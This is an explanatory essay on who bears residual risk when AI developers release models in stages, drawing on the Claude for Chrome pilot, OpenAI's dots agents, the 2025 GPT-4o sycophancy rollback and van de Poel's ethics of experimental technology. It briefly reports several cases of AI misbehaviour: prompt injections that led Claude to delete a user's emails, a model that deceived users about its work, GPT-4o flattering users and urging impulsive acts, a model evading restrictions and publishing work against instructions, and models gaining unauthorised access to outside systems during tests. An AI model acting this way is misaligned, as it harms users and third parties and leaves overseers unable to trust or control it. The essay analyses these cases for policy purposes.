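# Who bears the residual risk when AI developers release models in stages to learn about safety

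## What residual risk is and how AI systems are released in stages

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often release a new system to a small group first, watch how it behaves, fix problems and then give more people access. This practice is called incremental deployment, though OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls it iterative deployment. The fixes protect people exposed to the system later. The early cohort, meaning the people exposed before the wider release, encounters the system when its developer understands it least. So do third parties, people whom the system can harm although they do not use it. Whether this is fair is a question of ethics and policy that resembles an older dispute over where to put landfills and other hazardous sites.

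For example, on 26 August 2025 the developer Anthropic offered an add-on for the Chrome browser to 1,000 subscribers on Max, one of its paid plans, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*. The add-on lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Its best-known weakness was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Before the launch, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. In one, Claude followed instructions in a fake security notice and deleted the user's emails without checking. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, and the company launched the pilot with 11.2% of the attacks still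 succeeding.

That figure measures how often deliberate attacks succeeded, not the chance that a given subscriber would be harmed, which also depended on how many attackers were active and which sites people visited. Anthropic said it ran the pilot because internal testing could not reproduce how people really browse. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical, and it advised them not to use the add-on on financial, legal or medical sites.

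So the first people exposed to the faults were a thousand paying customers, who had been warned. Their correspondents were exposed too, because Claude could read their messages in the customers' inboxes, and nobody had asked them to volunteer. When Anthropic later opened the add-on to all Max subscribers, it reported a different test, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts at each task environment. Against an older model with the old safeguards, 10.7% of attacks succeeded. Against the newest model with improved safeguards, 1.4% did, which the company still called a meaningful risk. Most of the gain came from the safeguards, which alone cut the older model's rate to 2.0%. Anthropic did not report how much of the improvement came from the pilot.

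### Residual risk, and who judges it acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its tests and safeguards. The term comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines it as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on exposure. Incremental deployment first limits exposure. Giving 1,000 people access instead of a million reduces the total harm a fault can do, but each of the 1,000 still faces the same chance of harm.

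The guide ranks the ways of reducing risk. Safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, which must never replace the other two. Claude for Chrome had some of each: training against malicious instructions (design), filters and permission requests (guards), and the advice about financial sites (information). Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online engineering vocabulary, separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has also taken precautions. The distinction matters here because a subscriber who missed or ignored the advice carried more risk than one who followed it. ISO/IEC uses the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, health or lack of access to safety information.

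Part of the residual risk is unknown even to the developer. A standard definition quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, a drilling-industry glossary, says that it can include unidentified risk. The 11.2% figure covered attacks that Anthropic had thought of. In December 2025, outside researchers told the company of a serious security flaw in the add-on, which it has since patched, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. An early release is partly a search for such flaws, which turn up in the early cohort.

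Every product carries some risk, even a safe one. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a product is safe when its risk is tolerable, and risk is tolerable when people accept it "in a given context based on the current values of society". Somebody has to judge whether a risk meets that standard, because no measurement can settle it.

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but the provider has the duty to manage risk, so the company selling the system initially decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article permits testing in real-world conditions and requires providers to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. It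 is not yet binding. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Legal scholars have criticized parts of this design or tried to add detail to it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable and asked for cost–benefit reasoning and a larger role for the people affected. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable" using an established rule of safety regulation, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Both papers deal mainly with how much risk may remain. Article 9 has the same focus, apart from its clause on minors and vulnerable groups, so a provider could comply with it even if a small total risk fell almost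 entirely on a few people.

### The stages of a release

A typical release reaches five groups in turn, although developers often skip a step or merge two.

The developer's own staff use the system first. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September 2026, internally for weeks before customers had it. Internal use shows a developer how the system handles real work, and the developer can still stop with little disruption because no customer depends on the product. That September, OpenAI scrapped the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to the news report *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

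Developers then give access to invited outsiders, including hired experts, partner companies and selected customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with subscribers and software developers due "in the coming days". This stage shows whether a system can withstand skilled attacks and handle specialised work. Testers can report problems or stop taking part, but only the developer can halt the release. A gap of a few days before wider release also leaves little time to act on what testers find.

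Paying subscribers come next. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, AI agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and write software for users, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first, only subscribers to the Pro plan could have one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would help both the company and its users learn how people use them. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported that by 20 November the company was testing dots on its $20-a-month Plus plan. Anthropic also limited access that autumn to its own agent, Claude Duet, which CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes as a research preview for paying subscribers on a waitlist.

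Once subscribers use a system, its developer starts to see ordinary habits, careless permissions and requests that no tester would have invented. Control is also a little more dispersed, though people can stop only their own exposure. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users can pause a dot at any time and that workplace administrators can opt out. For eligible business customers, dots became available by default on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator refused.

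The fourth gate is country, where regulators outside the company can delay a release. Dots did not reach the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland until 2 December 2026, a delay that Ortiz attributes to the time regulatory approvals took. People elsewhere had by then used dots for two months, so Europeans started with the benefit of that experience, though nobody had planned to share the risk that way. Releasing in new countries can also expose faults that did not appear in the first ones, because languages, laws and kinds of fraud differ. In this case the third and fourth steps happened together, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced the European launch and the worldwide extension to Plus on the same day.

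The last stage is general release, which dots have not reached. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Rare faults appear only at that scale. If a fault affects one user in a million, a pilot with 1,000 users has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that a product tested in a small trial supervised by regulators may not work well on a large scale in a different setting. The developer can still withdraw the product after general release, and regulators may order changes, but by then many people's work relies on it.

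### Testing by attack and testing by use

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. In invited red-teaming, the developer chooses testers, often security specialists, and gives them access before release. These testers know the system may be faulty because their job is to find the faults. Anthropic has an internal red team and finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at inventing new attacks. A public red-teaming event is open to anyone who wants to join, usually for a fixed period and under set rules. It brings in more people and more unusual ideas, but the organiser has less control over who takes part and what they see.

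Ordinary use can test an AI system even when the user isn't trying to attack it. For example, a subscriber might ask an agent to tidy an inbox where a stranger's email contains a planted instruction, and the developer learns from the result. A red-teamer would normally use a dummy account, so a successful attack would destroy nothing of value, but the subscriber's inbox is real. The Chrome pilot fell between these cases because its members had volunteered and read the warnings but used their own accounts. Most people who subscribe to a product because it is useful have not volunteered to test it.

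### From GPT-2 to a principle

Incremental deployment of language models became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model and its source code because it feared misuse, but gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the danger overblown, some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter asking for the model. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

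By early 2025, OpenAI had made learning from release one of its stated principles. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves gradually, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led the company's policy research, disputed this account. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI had released the model "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and that this approach was not based on a belief in sudden jumps.

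Brundage seems right that the two episodes share a method, but the emphasis changed. In 2019 OpenAI held the model back mainly to protect third parties from malicious users. In the later statement, OpenAI treats public use as a source of safety knowledge, which early users help produce. It writes that it may still limit riskier future models to trusted users.

### Fairness to those who come first

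Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from environmental justice, a movement and field of research concerned with who bears environmental hazards and who makes decisions about them. It grew in the United States in the 1980s out of protests against toxic waste sites in poor and Black communities, and researchers have since studied how such sites are chosen. Distributive justice is fairness in who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, which in the Chrome pilot would mean comparing the thousand subscribers with those who joined later. Procedural justice is fairness in how decisions are made and who has a say in them, which would mean examining who set the terms of the pilot. Recognition concerns whose interests count at all, and would include those of the correspondents, whom Anthropic did not mention in its call for volunteers.

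A second distinction is between judging a risk ex ante, by each person's chances beforehand, and ex post, by who is actually harmed. Suppose that 1,000 people must enter a lottery in which one of them, drawn at random, loses $10,000. Ex ante, everyone faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of losing and the same expected loss of $10. Ex post, one person has lost $10,000 and the other 999 have lost nothing. If the organiser instead picked the loser by name, the ex post result would be the same, but the 1,000 people would not have faced equal risks beforehand.

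Staged releases raise both issues. Suppose a system has a fault that will harm 1 in 1,000 users, and a million people want to use it. If the developer releases it to all of them at once, the fault harms about 1,000 people. If the developer starts with 10,000 people, it harms about 10 of them. If the developer then finds the fault and cuts the rate to 1 in 100,000, it harms about 10 more among the remaining 990,000 users, which makes 20 in all. If the developer had chosen the first 10,000 at random, everyone would have started with the same chance of harm, about 1 in 50,000. But developers usually choose early users by subscription, waitlist and country, so some people can know in advance that they are in the group with the 1 in 1,000 risk.

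Even if releasing in stages lowers the total harm this much, the people exposed first may still have a complaint, depending on the alternative. They are no worse off than if the model had been released to everyone at once, because they would have run the same risk. But they run a hundred times the risk that later users do, and the harm done to ten of them led to the repair. If the alternative is a longer period of testing before anyone outside the company has access, their complaint depends on whether that testing would have found the fault.

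## The case that releasing in stages makes everyone safer

Developers who release in stages say that longer testing often would not have found the faults that appear after launch. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before launch, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody could predict all the ways people would use or abuse the model. Its early experience supports this. OpenAI began giving software developers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Testers look for what they fear, so another six months with the same testers may mostly produce more examples of faults they already know about.

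Even if some faults appear only in real use, the developer can choose how many people encounter them first. A small first release limits the damage, and the developer can withdraw the system before many people rely on it.

Developers also argue that society needs time to adapt. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI lists this among its reasons for iterative deployment, along with learning about safety and misuse and getting AI's benefits to people. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, schools, employers and security teams can adjust to one before the next arrives. OpenAI concludes that when progress is gradual, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". However, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says that with a riskier system it might release only a tool or technology that the AI had developed, not the AI itself.

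These reasons favor different sizes of first release. A small one limits damage, but society needs a wide one to adapt, since a school has nothing to adjust to while a thousand subscribers try out a browser add-on. The 2025 statement is mostly about a series of models that each reach the public, and Nolan noted that it did not mention releasing a single model in stages. A company could therefore follow the 2025 principle and still give an updated model to hundreds of millions of people within two days, as OpenAI did that April.

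The adaptation argument also depends on gradual progress. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would be that similar to one another. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the strategy for now, but only on condition that developers also use it to work out when they should stop. He counts several OpenAI models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, as plausible jumps. After a jump, precautions that worked on the last model may fail on the new one.

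### An older argument about control

The reasoning predates OpenAI, which does not cite earlier sources for it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the control dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

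Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace this idea to Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom. Popper, a philosopher, held that error is unavoidable and that knowledge grows when people expose their conjectures to refutation. Lindblom, a political scientist, favoured small changes to existing arrangements, with the people affected continually adjusting to one another. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that forbids every trial until someone has proved it safe gives up knowledge that would have made people safer.

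A small, closely watched release that the developer can withdraw fits this tradition well. But Collingridge and Lindblom also cared about who takes part. Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". The early users of an AI system have no veto over its wider release, and the people they correspond with have even less say. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the affected groups in advance, so his work does not settle who should have had a veto over a release such as the Chrome pilot. Still, it gives less support to a company that alone runs the trial, judges the result and decides on the next step.

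### What staging does to the harm

Suppose that 100 million people want to use a system with a flaw that harms 1 user in 10,000 each month. The developer finds the flaw during the first month and fixes it at the end, which cuts the rate to 1 in a million. If the developer releases the system to everyone at once, the flaw harms 10,000 people in the first month and 100 in the second. If it releases the system to 1 million people first and to the rest after the fix, the flaw harms 100 people in the first month and 100 in the second. Releasing in stages therefore cuts the total from 10,100 to 200.

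| Release | Harmed among the first million | Harmed among the other 99 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 101 | 9,999 | 10,100 |
| 1 million first | 101 | 99 | 200 |

As in the smaller example earlier, staging leaves the first users no worse off than if everyone had started at once, but it doesn't make them safer. They are 1% of users and bear about half of the remaining harm. The other 99 million get the whole benefit of staging and only have to wait a month for it.

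The first million could gain too, if a smaller release let the developer watch more closely and repair the flaw sooner. A repair after ten days would spare them about two-thirds of the harm. They could also gain if people took turns going first. Suppose the developer makes 100 releases like this one. Without staging, each user's total risk of harm is about 1 in 100. If the developer stages every release and chooses the first million by lottery each time, each user's risk falls to about 1 in 5,000. If the same million subscribers always go first, their risk stays at about 1 in 100 while everyone else's falls to 1 in 10,000. Companies that give each new product to their top-paying subscribers first are closer to this last case.

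All of these figures assume that the developer repairs the flaw before the wider release. If nobody discovers it in the first month, staging only postpones the harm, because the developer then releases the flawed model to 99 million more people and the flaw harms 10,000 people a month from then on.

A first group of a million may also be larger than necessary. Among 30,000 people, this flaw would harm 3 in a month on average, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. A developer that could recognise the flaw from a single case would therefore need to expose only 30,000 people. It could then repair the common flaws before expanding to a million people to find rarer ones.

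### What a month without harm can prove

Suppose the first million people use a system for a month and none is harmed. The true rate of harm may still be above zero. If each person independently has a chance *p* of harm, the chance that all *n* people escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

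If a million people use a model for a month and none are harmed, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the monthly rate of harm at about 3 in a million. At that rate, there would be 300 harms a month among 100 million users. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in a million, the developer would need 3 million people to use the model for a month without harm.

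Even that bound is optimistic, because the developer sees only reported harms. If victims report one case in ten, a month with no reports is consistent with 3,000 harms a month at full scale. Some harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, may take longer than a month to appear. The bound also applies to later users only if they resemble the early ones. If the early users are well-off subscribers who write in English, a good result among them is weak evidence about teenagers or people who write in Swahili.

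The result also holds only for the system that people tried. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, and each could have introduced new faults. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers future systems that keep learning from their users after release. Evidence from the first stage of such a system's release would start to go out of date immediately. The essay describes this kind of learning as still some way off for the leading models.

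### Two cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of staged release working. The company says it let a limited number of staff use a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Their use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed, including attempts to get round restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones still missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

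This is a company's account of its own success, and it gives no figure for "considerably more". Still, events followed the sequence that defenders of staged release describe, and no member of the public had to use the faulty version. But in one incident the model published some of its work against its instructions, and other people used that work before OpenAI withdrew it. They seem not to have been harmed, but OpenAI could not undo their use of it.

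The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went worse. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about their mental health. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few technologies are so easy to reverse. Collingridge's case studies included harder ones, such as nuclear power stations and high-rise buildings.

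OpenAI had gone through the earlier stages, and its automated tests looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's in-house expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named flattery as the problem, and none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to its testers' concerns, which it described as "the wrong call" a week after the launch.

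A larger first stage would probably not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so a trial with ten million users would have produced the same misleading approval with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI also suspected that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. Its A/B tests relied partly on such ratings too, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault.

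Staff were the early cohort in the 2026 case, and it worked. In 2025 they gave the only warning, and OpenAI would probably have found the problem before the public did if it had held the update back for a few more weeks of staff use or written a test for flattery, which requires no users. But staff would have been less likely to discover whom the flattery could hurt, because employees at work are not a good sample of people in distress. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

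Staff testing also involves too few people to rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, if 3,000 employees use a system for a month without harm, the true monthly rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 users, or 100,000 harms a month among 100 million users. Staff can find common faults and take some of the risk off the public, but they cannot show that a system is safe enough for everyone.

Keeping a system inside the company does not always protect outsiders either. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that advanced AI can do harm during development and testing, before any release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents similar to this, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration error had connected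 the tests to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one incident, from January 2026, which it found only in August. That discovery took about seven months, while the two-stage calculation allows one.

### The burden of proof and the pressure to widen access

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy lead who disputed the company's history of GPT-2, also objected to what he saw as the purpose of the 2025 statement. He thought OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted, and that otherwise the company would "just keep shipping", as Nolan quotes him. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

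OpenAI can reply that, according to the same statement, the best time to act is before risks have fully materialised. Yet about seven weeks after Brundage's criticism, the company set aside its own testers' doubts about GPT-4o because the doubts were subjective and the numbers looked good. Afterwards it changed the rule, promising to block launches when qualitative signals point to problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches. In doing so, it conceded a good part of Brundage's point. The rule of three also supports him, because a small release without reported harm is weak evidence that a large one will be safe. Ethicists who regard release as an experiment on the public have proposed conditions that would put the burden on the developer from the start.

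Competition makes it harder to wait for better evidence. In the example above, a company that gives all 100 million people access even one day before the repair adds about 330 harms, more than the staged release causes in two months. But the company may lose customers each day it waits, and it bears that loss itself, while users bear most of the harm from early release. Collingridge listed competition among the obstacles to correcting a technology, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that governments and AI companies would have to ensure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

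Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's record is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a charge by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety steps that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to its model Mythos. Both men may be right about the facts, because a company can give up money for safety and still decide for itself when to stop. The early cohort then has to trust its judgement.

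### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Korzekwa worries most about an AI system that gains influence outside the setting its developer intended. The damage could then be immense, and fixing the next version would be too late. A small first release does not protect against this kind of harm, because one copy in the wrong place could be enough to cause it.

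OpenAI replies that it would test such systems in secure settings or give them only to trusted users. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes open releases, in which anyone can download a model, from closed ones, which run on the developer's own computers. A developer can be bolder with a closed release because it can switch the model off. These answers are reasonable for products like dots or Claude for Chrome, but weaker for the gravest risks, which may arise before any outsider has access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates reversible from irreversible threats. For most of the kinds of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) it considers, it judges catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

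Ordinary harms can also be irreversible for the people who suffer them. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that didn't help anyone who had already acted on the flattering version's advice. "Repair" in the two-stage calculation means repairing the system. The hundred people the flaw harmed in the first month stay harmed unless somebody compensates them, and money cannot reverse some losses, such as a death or the exposure of a private medical record.

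### Whether a developer would notice

A developer can learn about safety from a first stage only if it can detect the problems that arise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

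The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The review also dealt with catastrophes, which are much harder to foresee than the faults most early users meet, such as an agent deleting a subscriber's inbox, which the subscriber will notice. METR's doubt therefore weakens the case for staging most where a model could hide the fault or behave well only when observed. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

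A developer could respond by letting outsiders see more. METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published that finding in November, too late to inform a decision in August about widening access to a model.

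## The view that release is an experiment on the public

Some philosophers and sociologists argue that releasing a new technology is an experiment on the public, and that whoever runs it should meet standards comparable to those for medical experiments. A hospital, for example, would need an ethics committee's approval before extending an experimental treatment to more patients. Such standards would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage wanted. They would also raise the question of whether the developer may use these particular people to learn, which adding up harms doesn't answer.

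### Where the idea came from

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives a short history of this view. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the test of whether an experiment was acceptable. In 1994 the German researchers Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer used the term "real-world experiments" for technologies whose risks nobody can predict before people use them. A European expert group made the idea a political complaint in a 2007 report (Felt et al.). The group thought that modern societies were unavoidably experimental but usually hid the fact, and it objected to citizens "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects".

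Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental only in part. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody has experience of storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years.

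By this definition, a new AI model is experimental however its developer describes it. The comparison with research is harder to reject when the developer gives learning as a reason for release. OpenAI lists learning about safety and misuse among its reasons for iterative deployment, so it cannot easily claim, as most companies can, that it is selling a product and that anything it learns is incidental.

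Research has special rules because the researcher's aims can conflict with the subject's interests. A doctor who treats a patient is supposed to act for that patient's good, while a researcher may expose the patient to a risk to help others later. Incremental deployment also exposes some people to risks that benefit others, since a fault that harms early users leads to a repair that protects later ones.

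The law mostly treats the two cases differently. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on human research subjects, applies to research that the government funds. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media platforms do not give consent, rarely know about the test and have no protection as research subjects.

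### How van de Poel derived his conditions

Van de Poel began with four principles that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in medicine: avoid doing harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence), respect people's autonomy, and be just. He then went through three codes for research on human subjects and labelled each article with the principle or principles behind it. The codes were the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners; the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's code for doctors; and the part of the Common Rule that lists the criteria for approving a study.

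Nearly every article fitted, but in two places he needed another label, responsibility, for passages about who must carry out a duty. He also noticed that the Nuremberg Code contains no specific obligations of justice, but the two later codes do. Concern about who bears the burden of research came later than concern about consent.

He then grouped similar articles and asked whether each obligation still made sense outside medicine. He kept some almost unchanged, such as the duty to stop an experiment that is doing harm, and rewrote others. Medical codes require that benefits outweigh risks, but nobody can weigh them for a technology whose effects are unknown, so van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. He added three conditions from writers on trial and error: deliberate scaling up from Popper, flexibility from Collingridge, and the protection of resilience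 (society's capacity to cope with surprises) from Wildavsky.

The result was sixteen conditions. Conditions 1 to 7 specify non-maleficence, 8 and 9 beneficence (9 also covers responsibility), 10 to 13 autonomy, and 14 to 16 justice.

### Why public approval replaces individual consent

Van de Poel's largest change concerns consent. He gives three reasons why Martin and Schinzinger's consent principle does not work for new technologies. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect. Even if it were possible, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Consent also requires information about the risks, and that information may not exist yet.

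Martin and Schinzinger foresaw the first problem and suggested that a group of similar people could consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, any member can still veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the result is no longer really consent. He therefore divides the principle into separate conditions. Subjects must be informed (condition 10), and a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment (condition 11).

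This reasoning is strongest for collective risks. One household cannot refuse the risk of a nuclear meltdown while its neighbours accept it, but one person can refuse a sunscreen containing nanoparticles. A chatbot's direct users are more like the people buying sunscreen. The developer knows who they are and could ask each of them for consent without giving anyone a veto over the others, although clicking "agree" may not be meaningful consent. The people those users write to are closer to the household that cannot refuse. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments that AI agents posted covertly on a Reddit debating forum in an unauthorised experiment, warns that rules centred on individual consent may also overlook harm to a community and its norms.

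Approval by a public body risks a tyranny of the majority. In the earlier example, staging protects the 99 million people who wait but not the million who go first. If the public voted on whether that particular million should go first, the other 99 million would have good reason to approve.

Conditions 12 to 16 are meant to prevent this. The first million would have a say in how the experiment runs and when it stops, and each could leave. Vulnerable people among them would have to be excluded, given extra protection or offered a particular benefit. Hazards and benefits would have to be fairly distributed, and harm would have to be reversible or, failing that, compensated. Condition 15 identifies the problem of the first million but does not solve it, because van de Poel does not define a fair distribution.

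### A chatbot release against the sixteen conditions

Suppose a developer runs a new chatbot model on its own computers. Staff and red-teamers test it, a small share of users try it in an A/B test, and everyone else gets it within days. Van de Poel wrote before such products existed, so the verdicts below are judgements based on releases like GPT-4o's.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
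| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Partly met | Internal tests come first, but developers can miss cheap ones, as OpenAI did with flattery. |
| 2. Monitoring of data and risks that respects privacy | Partly met | The developer can watch conversations but not what people do afterwards, and closer watching costs privacy. |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met | OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. |
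| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly met | Filters stop some dangerous requests, but the developer sets few limits on who uses the model or for what. |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Partly met | A small test comes first, but the GPT-4o update then reached everyone in two days. |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Partly met | The developer can swap models easily. Businesses that have built their work around one cannot. |
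| 7. No damage to resilience | Partly met | People can still manage without the chatbot, but their skills may fade and many rely on the same few companies. |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met | Hundreds of millions of people already choose to use chatbots, and many get useful help. |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly met | The developer runs the release, but it is less clear who answers for harm when another business builds on the model. |
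| 10. Informed subjects | Partly met | Users see general warnings about mistakes but seldom learn what the developer is still unsure of. |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Unmet | The company decides. Dots had to wait for regulatory approvals in Europe, which is a partial exception. |
| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Unmet | Users' ratings can shape the model, but users have no say in when the company widens or stops the release. |
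| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Partly met | A user can stop. A third party, or an employee whose employer has adopted the chatbot, often cannot. |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable subjects | Partly met | Developers set age limits and train models to respond to distress, but often cannot tell who is vulnerable. |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Partly met | Users get benefits along with the risks, while third parties may get only the risks. |
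| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Unmet | Restoring a model does not undo harm to a person, and a typical release includes no compensation scheme. |

Developers do best on the conditions that also help them build a working product, and worst on those that would require them to share power or money. Robaey and Simons (2015), in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, found a similar gap in public policy. They compared existing ways of managing uncertain technologies with six values for responsible experiments and concluded that only justice was lacking.

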